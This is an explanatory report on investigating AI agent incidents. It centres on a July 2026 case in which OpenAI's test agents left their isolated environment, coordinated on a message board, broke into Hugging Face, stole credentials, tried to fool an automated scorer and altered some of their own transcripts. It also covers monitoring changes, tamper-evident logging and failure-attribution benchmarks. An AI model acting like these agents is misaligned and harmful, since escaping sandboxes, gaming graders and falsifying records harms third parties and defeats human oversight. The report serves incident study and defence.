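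But we can learn almost nothing from four cases about how often records fail. These cases became famous because someone died, a company behaved badly or the technology was new. The missing Tesla file was found because the plaintiffs hired an expert to look for it, and nobody knows how many similar files have gone unnoticed. Successes are missing from the sample too, because a company that hands over a complete record after a minor crash attracts no attention. The cases are also a weak basis for comparing companies, because the vehicles, investigators and legal powers all differed.

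Three of the four companies also operated the cars themselves. Records from privately owned automated cars may be less detailed, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash until a lawyer contacts it.

NHTSA could get more representative data by randomly sampling the crashes already reported to it under its Standing General Order. It could pick 100, request the records, count how many of the seven questions can be answered from them, and measure how long the companies take to respond. If the records were inadequate in 20 of the 100 crashes, the true share among all reported crashes would probably be between about 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to decide whether the problem needs a new rule.

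## How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was investigated

The written reasoning of AI agents gives investigators a source that crash investigators lack, but there can be far more of it than anyone could read. Both the availability of this reasoning and its volume mattered in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

OpenAI outlines the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but they left it, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of its servers and took credentials and some private data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI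 never intended to release, and no person had told them to attack anyone.

### How the companies linked their inquiries

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through AI-assisted detection, and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it was working with outside forensic specialists and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data.

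OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the two companies connected their evidence. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own data.

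Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI had evidence that its agents had misbehaved but did not know they had harmed another company. The companies could match their records because the same identifiers appeared in both. Luck also helped, because the activity that triggered OpenAI's alert was directed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the attack.

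### Three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. It covers 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to an excerpt in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the company analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

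Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attacker did, but it did not have OpenAI's instructions to the agents. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release redacted transcripts, according to Fortune (August 2026). The timeline attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent", but the transcripts later showed that about 700 agents took part. The singular may just be imprecise wording, but a victim can't reliably tell from its logs how many agents are involved if they share credentials and servers.

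OpenAI's inquiry had the widest scope and the best access. Staff could search infrastructure logs, complete transcripts and the training runs that had produced the models. The inquiry took just over five weeks from the alert to the report. The report's table of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared server that later hosted the message board.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings. OpenAI hired it to assist outside lawyers, an arrangement that in the United States can keep an adviser's work confidential. The public report doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike helped validate.

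The independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis.

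| | Hugging Face | OpenAI, advised by CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The attack on its systems | Causes, attack, response and planned repairs | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Period covered | 9–13 July | 20 April to late July | 26 June–13 July, with almost all data from 7 July |
| Access | Its own systems and recovered sandbox logs | OpenAI's own records and staff | Data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine researchers |
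| Main data | About 17,600 actions | Infrastructure logs, transcripts and millions of past runs | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Duration | 11 days from disclosure to timeline | Just over five weeks | Six days on site, in the four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR and OpenAI agreed on a list of questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. OpenAI asked to include the last topic. The list covers most of what an investigator would want to know, but it omits what people and safeguards did (question 5 in the first section of this reference).

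The investigators could not rerun the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing an explanation by changing one condition, such as giving the agents only tasks they could solve.

### What each kind of data revealed

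The message board showed how the agents organised themselves. METR counted about 1,200 participants between 8 and 13 July. At first they mostly asked each other for help, but soon some were assigning work to others. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

Many messages were hard to understand without knowing what the sender was doing. For example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their last visit that it was part of an agent's name, usually that of the coordinator that sent many of the assignments.

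Investigators could use the transcripts to trace a message to the agent that wrote it, read that agent's reasoning and see which agents acted on the message. They found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and took part anyway, and that a few held back on ethical grounds. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

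METR and OpenAI emphasized different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their test tasks. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly motivated by that interest, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's shorter blog post is closer to METR's view, since it describes agents that kept attacking after they had the right answer.

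A developer that believes the agents were searching for solutions would try to keep the answers out of reach, but that would do little about agents that already have the answer and are trying to disguise how they got it. METR's explanation is better supported but still tentative, because an AI model sorted the 100 agents by motive, the investigators had no time to check its work closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted.

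The investigators filled some of the gaps by talking with OpenAI's researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data. One researcher also mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Testing that explanation was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

### How the findings changed with more data

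METR originally planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they substantially rewrote the report each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Main types of message and ethical reasoning clear; sophistication of the teamwork unclear |
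| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Sequence of the large joint projects clear, with most messages traced to their authors |

The early transcripts were a biased sample because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. Such a search misses agents that contributed in other ways.

To measure the gap, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The team had therefore seen less than a third of the relevant activity after four days on site.

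This test was probably the team's most useful contribution to the inquiry. On 3 August, METR had proposed using a broader set of data, but offered to continue with what it had if it could state the limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because assembling the rest would take substantial time. After OpenAI's own larger test confirmed the gap, it invited the team back to work with a more complete set.

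OpenAI selected the new transcripts with a simple search for any agent in the tests that had interacted with the main message board. METR then sampled another 100 messages. Using AI tools, it traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that its transcripts came from agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong for a sample of this size, because even with only one untraced message in 100, the true share from agents missing from the transcripts could be about 5%.

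Other investigators could use the same method wherever two systems have separately recorded the same events. They would sample entries from one record and look for them in the other to estimate how much the second record is missing. The method cannot estimate how much is missing from the first record, which here was the copy of the board, because investigators could not sample messages absent from it.

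### Limits of the independent investigation

#### Missing activity and approximate times

Even the final data had gaps. Some transcripts ended early and others lost a section when an agent's computer was reset, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also communicated through other channels that the copy did not cover, though probably much less often.

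The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for points where an agent had seen the time, for example by requesting the date from its computer, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times, so errors are probably larger in parts with few.

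The approximate times are accurate enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but often not enough to show which of two agents had an idea first, or whether an agent acted before or after another told it to. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when METR asked, so the information existed somewhere in its systems. Including exact times in every transcript from the start would have taken very little space.

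#### AI models as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, the full set would be roughly two billion words, which would take one person about 70 years to read full time. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

These AI readers made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

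GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule out that it had. Checking a sample with another developer's model would have reduced this risk. Hugging Face had already used an open model for its analysis, and OpenAI could have run one on its premises without sending transcripts to a competitor.

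METR writes that an investigation of this kind would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. This is clearly right, so future inquiries will need to decide how much of the AI's work people should check. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves, and the findings based on direct quotations are more reliable than those based on a classifier's count.

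#### Altered transcripts

METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. All the cases it identified were small, obvious tests, but the true share may be higher because better alterations would be harder to spot.

If an agent could influence the system that produced a transcript, an investigator cannot treat that transcript as independent evidence of what the agent did. Tamper-evident logging alone would not solve this, because it protects entries only after the system writes them. For any important action, investigators need a second record that the agent could not access, such as the network's logs or the victim's. Hugging Face's data could provide that record for actions that reached its servers, but METR's published method relies on data from OpenAI.

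OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict the finding. It says that agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs. METR could not address the discrepancy because the two reports came out on the same day and it had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

#### Redactions and excluded periods

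OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the research model and how often the agents' computers were reset. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Every such report should include a statement like this, because readers cannot judge the importance of a passage they have not seen.

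Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, contains almost none of the agents' own reasoning. The criticism is fair of the technical report, but the blog post OpenAI published with it quotes more than a dozen passages of that reasoning.

The agreed dates left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, in May and June, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Leaving out the attack also weakened METR's findings about the period it did cover. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed old messages, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

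### Did OpenAI have too much control over the inquiry?

The arrangement is open to criticism because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, decided what to redact, and gave feedback on the drafts. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

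METR replies that it stands by its conclusions and that outside researchers are very valuable while the company is still working out what happened. OpenAI's staff answered questions during a very busy period and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR calls this "an excellent precedent" for investigating similar incidents.

METR's independence made a difference. When the team demonstrated a gap, OpenAI provided more data, which led to the finding about altered transcripts. A company would have little reason to want that finding published. If METR had insisted on full control at the outset, it might have got no access.

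But under this arrangement, only OpenAI judged its staff's decisions before the attack, which probably most needed an outside view. The arrangement also came about under public pressure. AI executives were already demanding more details by 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI responded by promising a technical report and oversight by a board committee. A company whose agents cause harm that nobody else notices will face no such pressure, and nobody could make it follow the precedent without mandatory investigation powers.

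### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same series of tests and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the shared server had broken down, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents started a new message board the next day.

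OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response at the time were not aware of the board or its significance. The responders of 27 June had already identified the board, so the company had the information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. More detailed logs would not have fixed this failure, which Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

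On 5 July, before rebuilding the server, the responders took the old one offline and preserved its storage, which greatly helped the later inquiry. The rebuild wiped the message board for the agents, but the evidence survived, and OpenAI's table of events includes many entries from the old server. Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require this kind of copy.

Long retention also mattered, since the first entry in the table came 90 days before the alert of 19 July. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the default that Ezell and colleagues found at Anthropic, it would have lost everything from before 19 June, including the first message-board post on 12 May.

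### The later review and the incidents it found

After the attack, OpenAI ran improved monitoring tools over millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that some kinds of complex cheating, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. METR did not examine these runs, so the evidence for these increases comes only from OpenAI's analysis.

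More incidents came to light over the next two months. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months communicating through DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one of them, an agent reportedly removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that the incidents also prompted OpenAI to update its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

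Another four followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

These discoveries suggest that searching old logs is an effective way to find incidents, and that nobody had reviewed the logs properly when they were new. Delangue made the same point in August, calling analysis of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". The number of incidents is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of other developers, because a company that searches millions of runs will find more incidents than a company that doesn't look.

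Two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI after the July attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, later said the company had refused to answer. A New York legislator asked whether this proved the need for mandatory reporting.

Outsiders also investigated the incident without full disclosure from the company. On 25 September, researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The database entry also describes nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack. OpenAI said Parse's findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

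### What OpenAI changed

Before the attack, OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions, but they did not run on these tests. In its reports of 26 August, the company announced several changes:

- **Coverage:** monitors must run on all training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, they must also cover all other work with tools.
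- **Alerts:** the goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, with the most severe alerts paging someone at any hour.
- **Stopping:** if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- **Responsibility:** a new protocol is to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

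OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so catching these agents again is an easier test than catching a new kind of misbehaviour.

The stopping rule addresses the earlier failure more directly than the extra monitoring does. On 27 June an alert reached people, but they let the run continue. If the system had rated that alert as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the run unless they could show the alert was false.

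In October, METR and Redwood reported that their audit of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found flaws that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in production, but the auditors have not verified the fixes.

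## Tests of whether agent logs can explain a failure

After a real incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators have no answer key to check their conclusions against. Researchers can create one by causing failures on purpose, altering logs in known places, or asking experts to label old failures. They can then measure how often a log leads to the right explanation.

### The three *Auditable Agents* studies

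In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues draw on three studies, all done with tools they built. In the first, they scanned the code of six open-source agent projects without running it. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the AI model, so a manipulated model could make them run a harmful command.

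These findings do not measure logging, since a tool may record everything it does or nothing at all, however carefully it checks its input. They bear on audit records only indirectly, because an attacker who takes over a program can often falsify its log too. The total is also rough, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the scanner, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

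The second study tested Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. That would add about one second to a run of 100 calls, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds the AI model typically needs for each response.

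The result is good evidence against the objection that checking and recording every action is too slow, but weaker evidence that the checks work. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers chose the attacks. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would be consistent with a miss rate of about 6%. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls per task would trigger two or three false alarms per task, and waiting for a person to review them would take far longer than the checks themselves. The study did not test whether an investigator could explain a failure from the records.

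#### Recovering responsibility without a log

The third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examines what an auditor can learn when the agents' final text is the only surviving record. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, and an auditor who holds the keys can test which one best fits each stretch of text. In conversations between four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini, given only the text, assigned 19–32% correctly.

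The researchers then removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and asked AI models which agent was at fault. The models were right in 35–54% of cases with the original names, depending on how they read the transcript, and in 0–4% without them. When the researchers used the keys to recover the names, the models were right in 21.5–24.5% of cases.

The near-zero scores were almost guaranteed, because a model can hardly name an agent whose name appears nowhere in the text. The more informative result is that over three-quarters of the answers were still wrong after recovery. The method also requires developers to install the keys before a failure, and the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove or forge the signal. A company that installs keys in advance could usually keep an ordinary log as well. The keys would be most useful for text that has left the company,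 such as a paragraph copied into an email.

### How a hash chain detects a change

In a hash chain, a hash function, H, computes the fingerprint (hash) of each log entry from the previous hash and the new event:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th event and h(i) is its hash. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

Suppose an agent pays three invoices, for €250, €400 and €120. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 7.

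| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 7 × 31 + 250 = 467 | 467 |
| 2 | 400 | 467 × 31 + 400 = 14,877 | 877 |
| 3 | 120 | 877 × 31 + 120 = 27,307 | 307 |

Someone later changes the second payment to €900. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 467 × 31 + 900 = 15,377, so the hash should be 377, but the log contains 877. If the forger also replaces 877 with 377, the second entry passes and the third fails, because 377 × 31 + 120 = 11,807 gives 807 instead of 307. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every later hash as well.

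The toy function is easy to defeat because changing €400 to €1,400 leaves the last three digits, and therefore the hash, the same. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a hash chain for decisions about what an agent may do. Each row has a sequence number, so the verification program can tell a missing row from an altered one. The design also eases the conflict between keeping records and deleting personal data. The chain covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content, so an operator can erase the content after the retention period and still verify the chain. For example, an employer could delete old job applications and keep proof of the decisions. However, a fingerprint of something easy to guess, such as a phone number, might still identify a person.

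### What a valid chain cannot show

A forger who controls the whole log can change the second payment to €900 and store 377 and 807 as the new hashes, and the log will still pass every check. Deleting the third payment is easier, since the first two entries already form a valid chain. The auditor can detect either change only by comparing the log with a copy of the last hash, 307, that the forger could not alter.

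This is why *aiAuthZ* lets operators store the latest hash in an outside system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the log, and lists timestamping services and public transparency logs among the alternatives. The outside copy also has to be recent, because if the operator sends out a hash once an hour, someone could still remove almost an hour of entries from the end of the log without leaving a trace.

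Even with an outside copy, the chain protects only what the program wrote. If an agent writes "payment approved" when nobody approved it, the chain preserves the false entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a missing log entry. A company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company with an attachment. The agent's signed log is valid and lists three such emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The log's hash chain does not help determine which of these happened.

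Zhao and colleagues also prove that such a claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email with no recorded approval disproves it if the record of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, and the agent's own log cannot provide that. The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it.

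### Comparing the log with an outside record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on working agent software. The harness, the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools, usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

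Harnesses can also lose information without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections and one other kind left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also had AI models examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

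The researchers next tested whether careful readers notice a false record. They changed one item in each of 115 records and showed the originals and altered copies separately to three AI models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
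| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, mainly because it tended to flag logs whether or not they had been altered. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not spot them even with both versions side by side, so readers would probably catch a larger share of cruder alterations.

With the same records, the three models named the fault in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. A log can therefore lead an investigator to the right explanation and still be poor evidence in a dispute. The models also overstated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

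Dai and colleagues added a second log that the harness cannot write to. It records all messages to and from the AI model, every program that starts and every file that changes. A script then looks for items that appear in only one of the two logs. With its rules fixed in advance, the script found 64 of 66 alterations in runs with GPT-5.5 and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves.

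In one test, a record of the programs that ran revealed failures that were missing from the message log. The harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model received it, so the message log contained the false result too. The test program's own exit code showed the failure in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

The ledger works only if its operator is honest or someone else holds a copy. The AI model's provider often keeps one, and its copies of 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. The experiment covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the comparison would work on runs lasting days.

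### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

In many systems several agents share a task, and an early mistake by one can surface much later in the work of another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether AI models can trace such failures. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm designed most of these systems, but 58 of the runs come from a single system that people built by hand.

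The correct answer for each run is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts identified these errors by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They were at first unsure of 15–30% of their answers, so a perfect score on this dataset would partly reflect agreement with their judgement calls.

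Zhang and colleagues gave models the whole log at once, gave it to them one step at a time, or had them narrow the search by repeatedly halving the log. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The table compares scores from *AgenTracer* (2025) and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In each case, the model did not have the correct answer to the agents' task.

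| Model and method | Agent, algorithm-designed | Step, algorithm-designed | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 59.5% | 21.9% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 57.1% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Opus 5, one step at a time (2026) | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs (2026) | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the progress on finding the step seems to come from better models. Even with the simple step-by-step method, Opus 5 did far better than the 2025 models. The graphs added another 13 points on the algorithm-designed systems but only 3 on the hand-built one. *DeFA* (2026), which links each step to its sources and later effects, reached 52.7% accuracy in finding the exact step on Who&When with GLM-5.2.

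The hand-built system is probably the better guide to products that companies deploy, and there even the best method picked the wrong step in about 70% of runs. But its score of 29.3% comes from only 58 runs, 17 of them correct, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 42%. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model is doing anything sophisticated. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a simple program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task scored 17.2% on the same 58 runs, the same as GPT-4o.

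Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReCast* that the first mistake is hard to find because it may look reasonable and its consequences may appear only several steps later. A reader who looks for the first obviously strange entry will often find one of those consequences instead of the mistake.

Scoring only exact matches can also make models look worse than they are. *VERSE* (2026) injected single faults into successful runs. When the fault made an agent finish too early, the model that diagnosed the failure named the message right after the fault in all 169 cases. Exact-match scoring counts all 169 answers as wrong, even though an investigator using them would have found the problem.

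### High scores on artificial failures

Labelling real failures is slow, so larger benchmarks create artificial ones. *CatchBench* (2026) does this because there are not many labelled real failures of one type it studies. Researchers then know exactly where each fault is, but adding a fault may leave traces that a real mistake would not.

*DeFA* found the exact faulty step in 80.3% of runs on the text part of Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with artificial errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives reason to be careful with such scores. Xu and Gao built a simple word-based classifier that reads each step without the task or the other steps. In the two agent systems whose logs include written reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs.

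In one of the two systems, ALFAgent, the logs contained no reasoning after the artificial error, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. AI models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored 99.7–100%, against 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields in the logs with plausible reasoning, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. General models without this training lost at most 9 points, so *DeFA*'s score with GLM-5.2 may depend less on such clues.

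Another dataset, AFTraj, mixes artificial and natural failures. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied on it at 50.3%, but for very different reasons.

| Failures | Word-based classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 artificial | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| 55 natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |

GPT-4.1 would be much more useful to an investigator, but the combined score does not show this. Benchmarks should report natural failures separately, even if there are few of them.

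The evidence conflicts on whether models are better at locating a fault or identifying its type. In *VERSE*, which used 1,354 artificial failures, the model identified the fault's type far more reliably than its location. *DeFA* found the location in 80.3% of the Who&When Pro runs but identified the type correctly in 34–41%. The two benchmarks use different categories, which may explain much of the difference.

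*VERSE* also reports that the model's diagnosis was right 95% of the time when its confidence was above 0.85, which was the case in 45% of the runs. Investigators could then concentrate on the other 55%, but they would first have to check that the model's confidence is as reliable on natural failures.

### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

An agent's written reasoning may not show why the system chose an action (question 6). Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

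A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the remark, its reasoning has left out a cause of its answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models frequently do this, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests that alter the reasoning itself. For example, researchers insert a mistake and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not rely on that part of the text.

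Newer results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice exam. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

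These findings are reasonably consistent. An agent probably has to work out a long attack in writing, so its text is likely to be informative. But it can choose between two suppliers without writing anything, and the reason it states may be an afterthought.

Investigators should still want the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from ALFAgent logs, the accuracy of three general models fell by 42 to 46 points. That drop probably overstates the value of the reasoning, because most of the artificial errors in those logs were in the reasoning itself.

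Investigators can also test a stated reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. Suppose a hiring agent writes that it rejected an applicant for lacking a driving licence. The investigator adds a licence to the application and runs the agent again. If it still rejects the applicant, the missing licence was probably not the whole reason. The test requires access to the same model, and METR did not have access to the main model in the July 2026 incident.

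### Can an investigator replay a run?

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce a failure, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

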